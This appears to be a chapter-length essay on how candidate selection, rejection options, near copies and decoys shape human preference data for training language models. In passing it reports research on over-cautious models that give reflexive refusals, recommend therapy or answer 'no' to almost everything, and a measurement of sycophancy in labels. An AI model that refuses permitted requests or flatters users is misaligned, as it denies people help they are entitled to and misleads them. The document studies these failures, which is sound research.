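Some datasets let human labelers reject both responses. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) describes an NVIDIA dataset for which three to five labelers judged each pair. Labelers could say that either response was slightly better, better or much better than the other, or choose "Neither response is valid". They couldn't declare a tie, because the researchers wanted to discourage noncommittal judgments.

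The labelers' instructions limited the last option to egregious problems. One example is a question about the time in Singapore when it is 1pm in San Francisco. The two responses give 8pm and 10pm, and the right answer is 4am or 5am the next day. If both responses did what the prompt asked without a critical error, the labeler had to pick one, even if both could be much better. The grieving woman would probably have had to pick A or B under these rules, since both are reasonable replies to what she typed.

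Wang and colleagues excluded the "neither" annotations from the data. These were probably not very common, since fewer than 10% of the samples ended up with under three usable annotations, and that figure includes cases where labelers had skipped the task. It doesn't measure how often labelers chose "neither", though, because a pair with five labelers could lose two annotations and still have three.

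In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) kept the "neither" option for HelpSteer3, the much larger dataset behind NVIDIA's judge models. They removed the whole sample if even one labeler chose it. If each labeler independently had a 5% chance of choosing "neither" (an invented figure), this rule would remove 14% of the samples with three labelers and 23% of those with five.

Discarding these records makes sense if the only aim is to train a model to rank responses, since a rejection doesn't identify a winner. But it is also the most extreme way to reduce the number of rejections. In the remaining pairs, every labeler was willing to pick a winner, so a developer can't use them to find the prompts the models failed on. Rho and Lee make a similar complaint about HelpSteer2, where the rejections were used only to clean the data.

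HelpSteer2 also measures absolute quality, because labelers rated each response's helpfulness on a five-point scale before comparing the two. Two poor responses can both get a low rating. Wang and colleagues report that when the ratings were equal, labelers still consistently preferred one response 45.5% of the time, so the comparisons captured differences that the ratings missed. It seems sensible to collect both ratings and comparisons.

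Public comparison sites can record rejections too. Arena has offered voters a "both are bad" button alongside one for a tie. But if analysts count "both are bad" as a tie in a Bradley–Terry ranking, the rejection is lost, because each model gets half a win, exactly as if both responses had been excellent.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how about 1,000 people from 19 countries ranked sets of four responses to prompts on which people's values differ, such as political questions. OpenAI wanted to compare their views with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. For each prompt, it generated three responses to represent different realistic opinions and took the fourth from GPT-4o.

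OpenAI's account of the exercise covers rankings, explanations and scoring criteria but not rejection. Participants could probably reject responses, though, because the records OpenAI has published from this line of work include a separate field for marking any of the four responses as unacceptable, with a reason. Fourteen people judged the same four responses to a prompt about whether people should stop eating beef. Nine rejected the response that told everyone to stop, and the other five rejected nothing. One of the nine rejected all four responses but still ranked them, with one about personal freedom at the top, so anyone who saw only the ranking would conclude that this person liked that response.

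### Learning only what to avoid

Bai and colleagues ran into this problem in practice in 2022. Earlier in their project, many of their policies gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The researchers concluded that they had trained the policies too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness, and they traced part of the difficulty to how they had collected their labels.

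In the dataset on harmful behaviour, labelers picked the more harmful response and continued the conversation with it. This let them explore how badly the model could behave, which was useful for the team's other research. A reward model can learn from such labels by scoring the other response higher. But that response was only the less harmful of the two, and after the first turn it came from a conversation the labeler had already steered toward harm.

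Bai and colleagues thought that a reply like "I can't answer that" was probably enough for a very good harmlessness score. They would have preferred a "hostage negotiator", their term for an assistant that explained why a request was harmful and perhaps tried to talk the person out of it. Their labels showed the policy what to avoid, but beyond the first turn they gave it no examples of sophisticated replies to harmful requests.

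Bai and colleagues partly fixed the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning. For future datasets, they proposed that labelers choose the best possible response instead of the most harmful one. According to a footnote, one obstacle was that some labelers in early versions of the experiment were confused about having to provoke harmful behaviour and then pick the least harmful response, so they often made errors. The researchers planned to write clearer instructions.

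Their proposal seems right, since conversations would then continue from the better response. But it could only teach the policy to negotiate if some candidates did so. When both candidates are curt refusals, the labeler has to choose a curt refusal. An outside option would at least have let labelers record that neither was what they wanted.

### What a rejection reveals

Suppose the woman had been able to reject both A and B, and did. We would know that neither response gave her what she wanted, which we can't learn from her click on A, but we still wouldn't know that she wanted a psalm.

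The earlier example with clarity (c) and religious comfort (s) shows why. Responses A and B score 3.6 and 1.6 under all three rewards she might have (4c, 4c + 3s and 4c − 3s). If her threshold is 5, she rejects both 78% of the time, whichever reward she has. We would have to show her response C, the one with the psalm, to tell the rewards apart. If we offered C alone, she would accept it 14% of the time under the first reward, 77% under the second and about 1% under the third.

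A rejection is therefore mainly a reason to try a different kind of response or to ask for a written explanation of what was missing. In a study that started from the same prompts as its 2025 exercise, OpenAI also asked people to rate criteria that a hypothetical response could meet. These criteria can describe things that none of the four responses does.

Labels from people who don't reject anything are harder to interpret. The 14 people who judged the responses about beef disagreed about what was unacceptable, so the threshold for rejecting a response varies from person to person. It also varies with the instructions. HelpSteer2's labelers, for example, had to accept anything short of an egregious failure. Combining labelers' judgments hides these differences. A fitted reward of zero could mean that everyone was undecided about a response, or that half of them would always accept it and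 the other half never would.

Labelers' expectations probably matter too. Bai and colleagues found that labelers' choices separated some of their models less clearly than in an earlier study. They thought the main difference between the two studies was how they sampled the responses, but they also suggested that labelers' expectations might have changed because labelers had mostly been talking to better models by then. This is only a guess, and it concerns comparisons, not rejections. Still, people probably don't judge an assistant's replies by the same standard in 2026 as they did in 2022.

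Low expectations can completely hide an unmet want. If the woman assumes that an AI assistant would never offer a prayer, she may decide that response A is the best she can get and accept it, even if she has a button for rejecting both.

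## How alike the candidates are, and what more varied ones reveal

Labels can only show how much people value religious comfort if some candidate sets contain both a religious response and a secular one. How often that happens by chance depends on how rare the religious ones are. If a fraction p of a model's responses to the grief prompt are religious, the chance that four independent draws include at least one is

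1 − (1 − p)^4

This is 15% when p is 0.04 and 4% when p is 0.01. With two candidates, it is 8% and 2%. When p is 0.01, the woman would have to read 69 candidates to have an even chance of seeing at least one religious response.

Even a large dataset may have few candidate sets with both religious and non-religious responses, because p differs between prompts. If p were 0.01 for every prompt, about 4% of candidate sets would include a religious response, or 4,000 out of 100,000. But if a model always writes religious responses for 1% of prompts, such as requests for a church eulogy, and never for the rest, the average p is still 0.01 and no candidate set contains both kinds.

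### More random wording, similar answers

Raising the temperature can change the wording of responses without changing their advice, because temperature works on one token at a time and the same secular condolence can be worded in many ways. At a higher temperature, one sample might open with "I'm so sorry" and another with "That sounds really hard", and both would still recommend friends and a counsellor. A psalm only appears if the model picks a token that leads towards religion. If such tokens are improbable throughout, a temperature high enough to make them common also makes a lot of nonsense common. Many systems also use top-p sampling, which at a setting of 0.9 restricts each pick to the most probable tokens that together account for 90% of the probability. A religious opening with a 1% chance may then never appear.

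Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) illustrate the same problem in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* with the prompt "I'm struggling with a loss", where one group of users wants their faith affirmed and another wants a secular reply. When they tested 21 models at different temperatures, more randomness did not consistently produce a wider range of values. Even at a temperature of 1, GPT-4o answered "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" four times with "Of course!" and a question about what was on the user's mind.

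*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) measured this kind of repetition on a larger scale. The researchers sampled 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests that people had made to a chatbot. They turned each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculated how similar the embeddings were. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's responses to the same request was above 0.8. A sampling method designed for variety, at a temperature of 2, reduced the most extreme repetition, but 61% of pairs still had a similarity above 0.8.

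For comparison, responses to randomly chosen requests had similarities between 0.1 and 0.2. That gap exaggerates the problem because two answers to the same request are bound to share a topic, and Jiang and colleagues say the random comparison isn't a matched baseline.

Using several models adds only limited variety, because different models often give similar responses. Jiang and colleagues found average similarities of 71% to 82% between responses from different models. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, the metaphors formed two main clusters, a large one in which time is a river and a smaller one in which it is a weaver. People often compare time to a river too, so the prompt probably explains some of the similarity. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, used several identical phrases to advertise the same phone cases. Jiang and colleagues don't know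 why the models are so alike, but they suggest shared training data or training on text that other models wrote. The 104 models on compar:IA therefore probably offer much less variety than one would expect from so many models.

Embeddings are a crude way to tell whether models leave out things people want, though. Two replies to the grieving woman could have very similar embeddings even if only one included a psalm. To find out, we need to know which values the models' responses express and what people choose when those values differ.

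### What people chose when the values differed

Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, studied this by surveying 15,000 people. The polling company YouGov recruited nationally representative samples of 3,000 adults each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The researchers wrote 60 everyday prompts, such as "Help me talk to my mom", and each participant saw 20 of them and chose among four responses to each.

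Most of the response sets varied along one of two scales that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One scale runs from traditional values, such as religion, family ties and respect for authority, to secular-rational values, such as reason and individual choice. The other runs from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as autonomy, tolerance and a say in decisions.

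Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, one of Meta's open models, wrote all the responses. One of the four was its default answer. For the others, the researchers asked it for different perspectives on a value scale, then selected one response from each end and a balanced one. On one scale, a participant scored 1 for choosing the secular-rational response, 0.5 for the balanced one and 0 for the traditional one. The other scale worked the same way, with self-expression at 1 and survival at 0. The researchers then averaged each participant's scores. In every country, participants' averages centred on "balanced" but spread widely in all directions.

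The researchers then had 21 models, including versions of Claude and Gemini, answer the same prompts freely, 20 times each. A judge built on GPT-4o decided which side of the balanced response each answer fell on. In English, nearly all the models' averages were in the secular-rational and self-expressive corner of the chart. The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values.

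The main result is that the models' English responses align with only 41% of human preferences. To calculate this, Zhang and colleagues took the lowest score that any model had on each scale and counted the participants whose average scores were at least that high on both. Nobody asked the other 59% about the models' answers, so we can't conclude that those people disliked them.

The calculation favors the models in that the lowest scores on the two scales can come from different models, so a typical model covers fewer people than the group does. It also puts the models at a disadvantage, because the judge could return a tie only if it contradicted itself with equal confidence when the responses swapped places. An answer barely more secular than the balanced one therefore usually counted as fully secular, whereas people could pick the balanced response and get 0.5.

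Some of the spread among people is probably also noise. If the response sets were evenly divided between the two scales, each participant saw about seven for each. The main analysis leaves out every set in which the participant picked the default response, which would leave a typical American with about three choices per scale. Someone who chose at random among the three selected responses would then have an average below 0.2 or above 0.8 about 30% of the time. People very likely do differ over tradition and religion, but they may differ less than the chart suggests.

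Participants picked the default response 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India, compared with 25% expected from random picking. Zhang and colleagues excluded these choices because the default usually leaned secular-rational or self-expressive, which gave one end of the scale two of the four places. That is reasonable if the aim is to measure values, but in the United States the model's ordinary answer was more popular than the three deliberately varied alternatives combined. People may have liked its values, or it may just have been better written than answers the model produced as a batch of "perspectives". With the default choices included, the averages shift towards self-expression but remain balanced between traditional and secular-rational, and a significant share of people in every country still lean towards survival values.

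The survey is therefore good evidence that models lean in one direction, but weaker evidence that most people mind. It covers models from early 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may differ. The researchers chose the two scales by drawing on an earlier exploratory study with about 200 people per country. Participants in that study could describe an alternative if none of the responses suited them, and they wrote their own ideal responses to four prompts. Of the four value dimensions the researchers had in mind, the two that became the scales stood out most.

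### Asking for responses that differ

Zhang and colleagues argue that models can express other values but don't by default. Their remedy is negatively-correlated sampling, which generates a candidate set so that one kind of response makes similar ones less likely. They tell one model to "Generate four responses that represent diverse values" and have it write all four in a single output, so each response can depend on the earlier ones. If the first two replies to a grieving person are secular, a model that follows the instruction is more likely to make the third religious.

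On the survey prompts, the average share of candidate sets with at least one traditional response rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with at least one survival response rose from 30% to 53%. If the chance of drawing a traditional response were the same for every prompt, the 15% would correspond to a 4% chance per draw, and a developer would need 23 independent draws per prompt to reach 60%. The instruction mentions neither tradition nor security, so these gains didn't come from naming the values being measured. However, 40% of the sets still had no traditional response, and nearly half had no survival response.

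How well it works also seems to depend on the model. For the prompt "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?", GPT-4o's new set included a suggestion to spend just five minutes on the task and a remark that life isn't all about productivity. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct produced four responses that warmly endorsed taking a break.

### Whether a policy can learn from more varied candidates

Zhang and colleagues tested whether this variety affects training, using prompts from PRISM. They chose PRISM because it is about as favourable a case as existing datasets offer. Its participants were more demographically balanced than most labelers, they talked to the models about their own values, and the responses to their opening prompts came from 21 models, all older than the 21 in the survey. The researchers used only the opening turns because the candidates in later turns all came from whichever model the participant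 had preferred at the start.

The dataset had three versions. The candidates were independent samples from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct in one, negatively correlated samples from the same model in another, and PRISM's original responses from 21 models in the third. In each version, a GPT-4o judge replaced the labelers and picked a candidate based solely on how well it expressed a particular type of value, such as traditional values.

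From these labels, the researchers tried to steer two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, towards each of the four values. They used four methods:

- giving the model ten chosen responses as examples in its prompt
- fine-tuning it to imitate the chosen responses
- DPO
- group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a kind of reinforcement learning in which the policy writes several responses to a prompt and the ones that score above the group's average become more likely

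The same judge then compared each steered model with its original version on 608 new prompts. A win rate of 50% means that the training achieved nothing. Here are the results for DPO, with the smaller model first:

| Value | One model, independent samples | 21 models, independent samples | One model, negatively-correlated samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 53%, 51% | 53%, 52% | 70%, 64% |
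| Traditional | 49%, 50% | 56%, 53% | 81%, 82% |
| Self-expression | 68%, 59% | 63%, 62% | 96%, 87% |
| Survival | 51%, 58% | 62%, 60% | 81%, 85% |

Zhang and colleagues summarise the fine-tuning results as close to chance with independent samples and around 70–90% with negatively-correlated ones. This is roughly right for traditional and survival values. For secular-rational values, the win rates with negatively-correlated samples were only 54% to 70% across all four methods, perhaps because the original models were already so secular that there was little room to improve. Negatively-correlated samples still did best in 31 of the 32 combinations of value, method and model. The exception was steering the smaller model towards survival values by putting examples in its prompt, which gave a win rate of 43%, worse than the original.

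More varied candidates also helped with self-expression, even though models express that value anyway. This is probably because a value that all the candidates share can't affect the choice between them, just as a psalm can't if both responses quote it.

The main limitation is that an AI judge supplied every label, so the experiment doesn't show how people's labels would have worked. When the candidates tied on the value in question, the researchers picked one arbitrarily, which almost guarantees poor results with similar candidates. A person choosing among four secular responses would use some other basis, such as warmth, and the policy would learn about warmth.

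The judge also made mistakes, scoring 86% against the researchers' own labels on the traditional to secular-rational scale and 78% on the survival to self-expression scale. Zhang and colleagues argue that this matters little because the same judge labels the data and evaluates the results, so the experiment still tests whether a policy can learn the judge's preferences from a given set of candidates. That seems right, but it makes the win rates a best case. A person who cares about tradition also cares about accuracy, length and tone, so their choices would reveal much less about tradition than the judge's did.

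The results for GRPO are less reliable than those for DPO. With independent samples, policies trained towards survival or traditional values tended to collapse into refusals, and some answered "no" to almost everything. To prevent this, the researchers often used a stronger KL penalty than with negatively correlated samples. The stronger penalty alone would limit the win rate, whatever the candidates were. The researchers changed the DPO penalty in only one setting.

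### What happened when people labelled varied candidates

Zhang and colleagues then collected labels from people in the same five countries. Their Community Alignment dataset has 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 paid labelers, and two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. In the first turn of each conversation, labelers chose among three negatively correlated responses and one default response. In later turns, all four were negatively correlated. At least ten people labeled each of 2,582 prompts, so readers can see how much people disagree about the same candidates. Labelers also explained many of their choices in writing. The labelers aren't representative of their countries. They all needed some English, most were highly educated, and 69% of those in India were men.

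*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), by other researchers, examines the dataset for sycophancy, models' tendency to agree with users too readily. In a sample of 3,144 candidate sets from the English-language part, the chosen response was uniquely the most agreeable in only 4.8%. Compared with rejected responses, it was more agreeable in 16.5% of pairs, less agreeable in 15.7% and equally agreeable in 67.8%. These labelers don't seem to have rewarded agreement for its own sake, but two-thirds of the pairs couldn't have revealed such a preference, because asking for responses with diverse values hadn't made them differ in agreeableness.

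Zhang and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their own evidence. It is a serious problem if labels from similar candidates fail to reveal even two very broad value scales. But the success of negatively-correlated sampling on those two scales is weaker evidence that it helps with preferences in general.

Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *PLURAL*, where they wanted models to reflect the values of particular countries. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on Community Alignment and compared its answers on 900 dilemmas with a country's profile in GLOBE, an international study of managers' values. The training brought moderate gains for India and none for Brazil.

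They had more success with their own dataset, which they built from people's answers to a values survey. For each participant, a language model writes a prompt, a response that fits the person's survey answers and one that takes a contrasting position. The two candidates therefore differ in the relevant value by design. Training on this data reduced the gap between the model and a country's profile by 16% to 28%, depending on the country.

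This comparison doesn't test negatively-correlated sampling, and the result in Brazil may plausibly reflect disagreement among Brazilian labelers. Zhang and colleagues found that people within each country disagreed a lot on everyday prompts, while the two value scales explained little of the difference between countries. If Brazilian labelers make opposing choices, training one model on all of them may not change it much.

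Reward models also have difficulty with this kind of disagreement. Jiang and colleagues collected 31,250 human judgments of model responses, with 25 people judging each item. They report that reward models and AI judges matched human ratings less well on responses that divided people, even when the responses were similar in overall quality. More varied candidates make such divisions visible in the labels, but the divisions are still lost when each response gets a single score for everyone.

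### Stereotypes on request

A developer who asks a model for diverse responses may get caricatures. In one of the example sets in Zhang and colleagues, Llama's reply to the procrastinating user begins "As someone who values productivity, I have to ask". For the final dataset, the researchers instructed the model to avoid openings like "As a X", which suggests that they had noticed the problem. But removing the opening doesn't necessarily improve the rest of the reply.

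Suppose the grieving woman gets a religious candidate, but it offers only a misquoted psalm and some platitudes about God's plan. She might well prefer response A. The label would then count against religious comfort, even though she only disliked a poor imitation of it. A bad example of what someone wants could be worse for the reward model than no example, because the labels would support the wrong conclusion instead of leaving the question open. Developers could check for this by asking religious people whether the religious candidates are good before using them to measure how much people want religious comfort.

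Evaluations can have the same weakness. Agarwal and colleagues asked people in India and Brazil which of two responses was "more typical" of their country's values. Evaluators chose the model trained on the survey-based data over the one trained on Community Alignment 62% of the time in India and 52% in Brazil. A response that exaggerates national values might do well on this question even if nobody would want it from an assistant. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge the line between representing a culture and stereotyping it is unclear.

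Negatively-correlated sampling is an easy improvement, and there is little reason not to use it. But even at its best, it only produces responses that a model can write when asked.

### Do 21 categories cover what people want?

*Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* uses GPT-4o to infer the reasons behind votes on Chatbot Arena, and concludes that 21 categories cover more than 90% of "all real human preferences". If so, more varied candidates would reveal little that existing ones don't.

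The researchers started with 18,319 votes, after dropping ties, longer conversations and languages other than English. GPT-4o's explanations for these votes contained 4,469 different preferences, which it grouped into 230 categories. The researchers kept the 21 categories that applied to at least 1% of the votes. The most common were clarity (48% of votes), thoroughness (39%) and accuracy (29%).

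The 90% figure comes from a separate survey of 50 people. Each saw 20 pairs of responses, learned which response "most people" preferred, and ticked possible reasons from a list of five, plus "other reason(s)". They ticked "other" 8.35% of the time, and the researchers infer that the categories cover the rest. But the participants were guessing why someone else had preferred one existing response to another, and nobody asked what they would have wanted themselves. They could also tick several reasons, and a reason like clarity fits almost any answer.

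A related figure, 89%, is hard to interpret for a different reason. In different places, the researchers describe it as three different quantities: the share of the 4,469 preferences that the categories represent, the share of the dataset they cover, and the share of variation between individuals. According to their tables, the 21 categories contain 2,752 of the 4,469 preferences, or 62%.

Whatever the right number is, coverage measures how well the categories explain people's choices between the responses they saw. The grieving woman's wish for a psalm, which GPT-4o could not have inferred from A and B, does not lower coverage. Coverage could reach 100% on a dataset that contained no religious responses.

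Several steps in the method also make unusual wishes less likely to appear. The researchers asked GPT-4o for the most likely "stylistic" reasons, which steers it away from values, and the 1% threshold removes anything rare. They attribute the emphasis on clarity and accuracy partly to Chatbot Arena's technical questions and to the many weak models in the dataset. With stronger models, accuracy would decide fewer votes because both answers would usually be right.

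The categories are still useful for describing this dataset. When the researchers trained a model on the votes that GPT-4o had attributed to conciseness, its responses became about 60% shorter, so those labels did contain a preference about length. Repeating the procedure on Community Alignment, without the word "stylistic", would be a good test of the broader claim, because it would show whether religion or family passes the 1% threshold when the candidates differ in them.

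## How the other candidates affect a choice

Varied candidate sets tend to be larger. Community Alignment's labelers, for example, chose among four responses rather than two. With three or more candidates, we need to consider how the others affect a labeler's choice between any two.

Independence of irrelevant alternatives is the assumption that adding a third option doesn't change the relative odds of the first two. If labelers pick A three times as often as B when they see only those two, they should still do so when a third response is added. The usual many-option version of the Bradley–Terry model makes this assumption. Each response's probability is proportional to e^score, so the odds of A against B are e^(r(A) − r(B)), whatever else is in the set. The model also constrains pairwise labels, even though they involve no third option. Each response has the same score whatever its opponent,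 so the odds multiply. If A beats B by 3 to 1 and B beats C by 2 to 1, A must beat C by 6 to 1 under the model.

### Near copies split the vote

Suppose labelers choose A and B equally often, and we add A′, which gives the same advice as A in slightly different words. All three responses have the same score, so the model predicts that labelers will choose each a third of the time. But people who preferred B have no reason to switch to a reworded A. If the others don't care which copy of A they get, B keeps half of the choices, and A and A′ get a quarter each.

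Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024) make this argument in *RLHF and IIA* with guesses about someone's favourite pet. Adding "feline" to "dog" and "cat" shouldn't make anyone less likely to choose "dog". They argue that preferences over text can't satisfy the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), because almost any message has near-equivalents.

Fitting the model to such choices distorts the scores. To reproduce a split of 50%, 25% and 25%, the developer has to score B about 0.7 points above A, which predicts that B would beat A 67% of the time in a direct comparison, when the true figure is 50%.

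The error can also make the reward model rank the wrong response first. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, 60% of people prefer one kind of response and 40% prefer another, and each candidate set contains two responses of the popular kind and one of the other. The two popular responses split the 60% and get 30% of the choices each, while the other response gets 40%. The reward model therefore gives the less popular kind a higher score, and training then makes that kind more common.

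This creates a perverse incentive, because the popular kind of response does worse when the starting policy writes it more often. Xu and colleagues simulated a policy that wrote the popular kind 80% of the time. After training on pairs of candidates, the policy reliably wrote what most people wanted, but after training on larger sets, it almost always wrote what only 40% wanted. In sets that contain both kinds, the popular kind loses if its share of the choices is smaller than its average share of the candidates. Its share of the candidates is always half in mixed pairs but averages about 66% in mixed sets of four, which is more than the 60% of people who want it.

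The same failure occurred with real text. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered the question "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?", and GPT-3.5 usually gave the shorter answer. GPT-4 also simulated the labelers, looking for a concise answer 30% of the time and an informative one 70% of the time. It chose GPT-4's answers about 70% of the time whether it saw two candidates or four. A reward model trained on pairs predicted about 70% of new choices correctly. A second model, trained on sets with one GPT-3.5 answer and three from GPT-4, did worse than chance and tended to score GPT-3.5's answers higher. The experiment used one prompt and simulated labelers, but the arithmetic would be the same for people who are indifferent between the three longer answers.

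If 30% of people wanted a psalm and each set had one psalm and three similar secular responses, the other 70% would split about evenly among the secular ones, and the psalm would be chosen most often. A rare kind of response can therefore be overrated when it appears beside several near copies of another response.

Xu and colleagues suggest that a developer could convert each choice into several pairwise ones, though they warn that this may have other flaws. The simplest conversion counts the chosen response as beating each rejected one, but this doesn't help in their example. The less popular response would still beat each popular one 40 times for every 30 losses, the same ratio that caused the problem. Full rankings would help, since the 60% would rank both popular responses above the less popular one. Negatively correlated sampling should also help by making near copies less common.

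Some training methods fail even with pairs. Inclusive learning, which is meant to make a policy reflect people's diverse preferences, uses the log-probability of each message as its score. Suppose 60% of people prefer an idea that has 10 possible wordings and 40% prefer one that has 100. To match choices between single messages, the policy has to make each wording of the first idea 1.5 times as likely as each wording of the second. But the second has ten times as many wordings, so the policy expresses the first idea only 13% of the time. Xu and colleagues expect the flaw to favour longer messages, since there are more ways to write them. They say it is "not pronounced" in the most common approach, which fits a reward model to pairs and then trains the policy on it.

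### Near copies in pairwise data

Comparing responses in pairs doesn't completely remove the problem if people disagree. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that adding a response very similar to one already in the dataset can substantially change the scores of a reward model fitted in the standard way. This can happen even when the data contain enough comparisons of every pair to reveal the true percentage of people who prefer each response.

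One set of scores can't match the choices of people with different rewards. When labelers compare every pair equally often, the fitted scores rank responses by their average win rate against all the others. This is much like the Borda count, a voting rule that gives candidates points for each rival they beat. Including a near copy of a response changes these averages by adding another opponent.

For example, let D be a clumsier version of B. Suppose 70% of people rank A first, B second and D last, and 30% rank B first, D second and A last. We then add a near copy of D:

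| Response | Average win rate with A, B and D | Average win rate after adding the copy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 70% |
| B | 65% | 77% |
| D | 15% | 27% |

B now gets the highest score, although no one's preferences have changed and 70% of people still prefer A to everything else. B gains because everyone prefers it to D, and D now counts twice. If everyone had the same reward and chose according to the Bradley–Terry model, the copy would do no harm, because enough labels would recover that reward regardless of which pairs people compared most.

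Procaccia and colleagues propose giving less weight to responses that resemble others. They represent each response as a point, such as an embedding, in the space of all possible responses. A response's weight is the share of that space that lies closer to it than to any other response in the data. They weight each comparison by the product of its two responses' weights. In one example, a point has a weight of 0.375, and adding a near copy brings the pair's combined weight to 0.42. They prove that this method is robust to near copies. In the table, if D and its copy shared D's original weight, B would go back to 65%.

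The researchers also tested the weighting method on descriptions of Paris. GPT-4o-mini wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of labelers, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Ordinary fitting gave romance the highest average score on the original data, but gave art the highest after the researchers added near copies. With the weights, adding the copies hardly changed the scores.

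Procaccia and colleagues don't say how common near copies are in practice. Jiang and colleagues found strong similarity between responses to the same request, which suggests that near copies could be common, but similar responses aren't necessarily interchangeable. The remedy assumes that people value responses with similar embeddings similarly. If a reply with a psalm had a similar embedding to the secular ones, the remedy would give less weight to the response the grieving woman wanted.

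### When the other candidates carry information

Near copies matter because of how developers analyse the choices, but other candidates can also change what a response means to the person choosing. In a well-known example, a diner orders chicken when the menu lists only chicken and steak, but orders steak when it also lists frog's legs. The diner may reasonably think that a kitchen that cooks frog's legs can be trusted to cook steak well.

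The economist Amartya Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argues that we can't tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's aims or values. In one of his examples, someone accepts a distant acquaintance's invitation to tea. If the acquaintance also offers cocaine, the same person may stay away, because the offer reveals something about the host.

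Labelers can learn from other candidates in the same way. In HelpSteer2, one response to the question about the time in Singapore says 8pm and another says 10pm. A labeler who doesn't know the answer might be undecided between them. If a third response also says 8pm, the labeler may well take the agreement as evidence and choose one of the 8pm responses. In that case, the near copy increases the total number of choices for 8pm instead of only splitting them between two responses. Relying on agreement is reasonable if the responses come from independent sources, but much less so if they are samples from one model that repeats its mistakes.

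Seeing a psalm among the candidates might also raise the woman's expectations of an assistant, so that she counts it as an omission that A doesn't mention faith. So if the odds between A and B change from one set of candidates to another, a developer can't assume that the labelers were careless.

### Decoys and side-by-side comparison

People also respond to extra options that give them no useful information. Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, asked 153 business students to choose between products in six categories, such as cars, beers and restaurants. Each product had two attributes. One beer, for example, was 80 cents cheaper, and the other scored 20 points higher for quality. They could add a decoy that was clearly worse than one product but not the other, such as a beer that was no cheaper than the cheap one and scored 10 points lower for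 quality.

Hardly anyone chose the decoys, but adding them made the products that beat them more popular. For example, 44% of students chose a particular car without a decoy, and 66% of a matched group chose it when the options included a decoy that it clearly beat. The effect was much smaller when 93 students repeated their choices two weeks later with the decoys removed. The favoured products' share was 56% with decoys and 53% without. Of the 109 choices that differed between the two sessions, 63% favoured the product that the decoy was meant to help. Huber and colleagues think many students repeated their earlier answers, which would have hidden part of the effect.

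The decoy effect is a more serious violation than vote-splitting. A near copy takes choices away from the response it resembles, whereas a decoy leads people to choose that response more often. Correcting for near copies would therefore not correct for decoys and might make things worse. If a candidate set contained A, B and a clumsy version of A, we couldn't be sure in advance whether the clumsy version would help A or hurt it.

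It is unclear how much this effect matters for text. Later marketing research has challenged how robust it is. It is also much easier to see that one beer is worse than another on two numbers than to see that one paragraph about grief is worse than another in every respect.

Seeing options side by side can also change which attributes people notice. In 1996, the psychologist Christopher Hsee asked students how much they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries but a torn cover. Students who saw both offered an average of $27 for the larger dictionary and $19 for the smaller one. Among students who saw only one, the averages were $20 for the larger and $24 for the smaller. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot until they see 20,000 beside it, but anyone can tell that a torn cover is bad.

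Labelers usually see responses side by side, but most users read one at a time. An answer with eight suggestions looks more thorough next to one with five, but someone who saw only the shorter one might not feel that anything was missing. Preference labels may therefore exaggerate the value of length and detail. But the side-by-side judgment may be the right one. A dictionary with twice as many entries is probably more useful, and comparisons worked better than rubric scores for the lawyers in Yang and colleagues' experiment.

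Direct tests of how decoys or joint evaluation affect people's judgments of chatbot responses are hard to find. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) examines a related weakness by testing whether labelers notice when someone secretly swaps their recorded choice. It cites earlier research in which people noticed only a third to a half of such swaps in their answers to moral and political questions. These findings suggest that some preferences are not very firm, but the swaps don't change the other candidates. *Instructed to Bias* (2023) uses Huber and colleagues' design, but language models make the choices, as they do in *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024). Both studies are relevant to AI judges, but they are not evidence about human labelers.

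A simple experiment with people could measure these effects. One group would choose among A, B and a worse version of A, and another among A, B and a worse version of B. A third group could rate A or B alone. Until someone does this on a reasonable scale, we can't say how large the effects are in preference datasets.

### Choosing the candidates as setting the agenda

In voting, the agenda-setter decides which proposals people vote on and in what order. Suppose three committee members rank three proposals X–Y–Z, Y–Z–X and Z–X–Y. A majority prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. If the committee votes between two proposals and then between the winner and the third, the third always wins. The agenda-setter can therefore make any proposal win by saving it for last, without changing anyone's preferences.

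Whoever selects the candidate responses has similar power. A developer who wanted B to score highest in the earlier table could add more versions of D. The simplest and most important power is leaving a response out, as happened to the woman's psalm. Developers don't usually intend these effects, since the candidates are mostly whatever the model writes. But labelers are worse off than committee members, who can see what is missing and complain.

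Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much value a population with varied preferences could lose under an alignment method. They assume that each person assigns every response a value between 0 and 1 and chooses between responses according to the Bradley–Terry model, using those values. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest average value any permitted policy could achieve to the average value of the policy the method produces. A distortion of 2 means that, in the worst case, people get half the average value they could have had.

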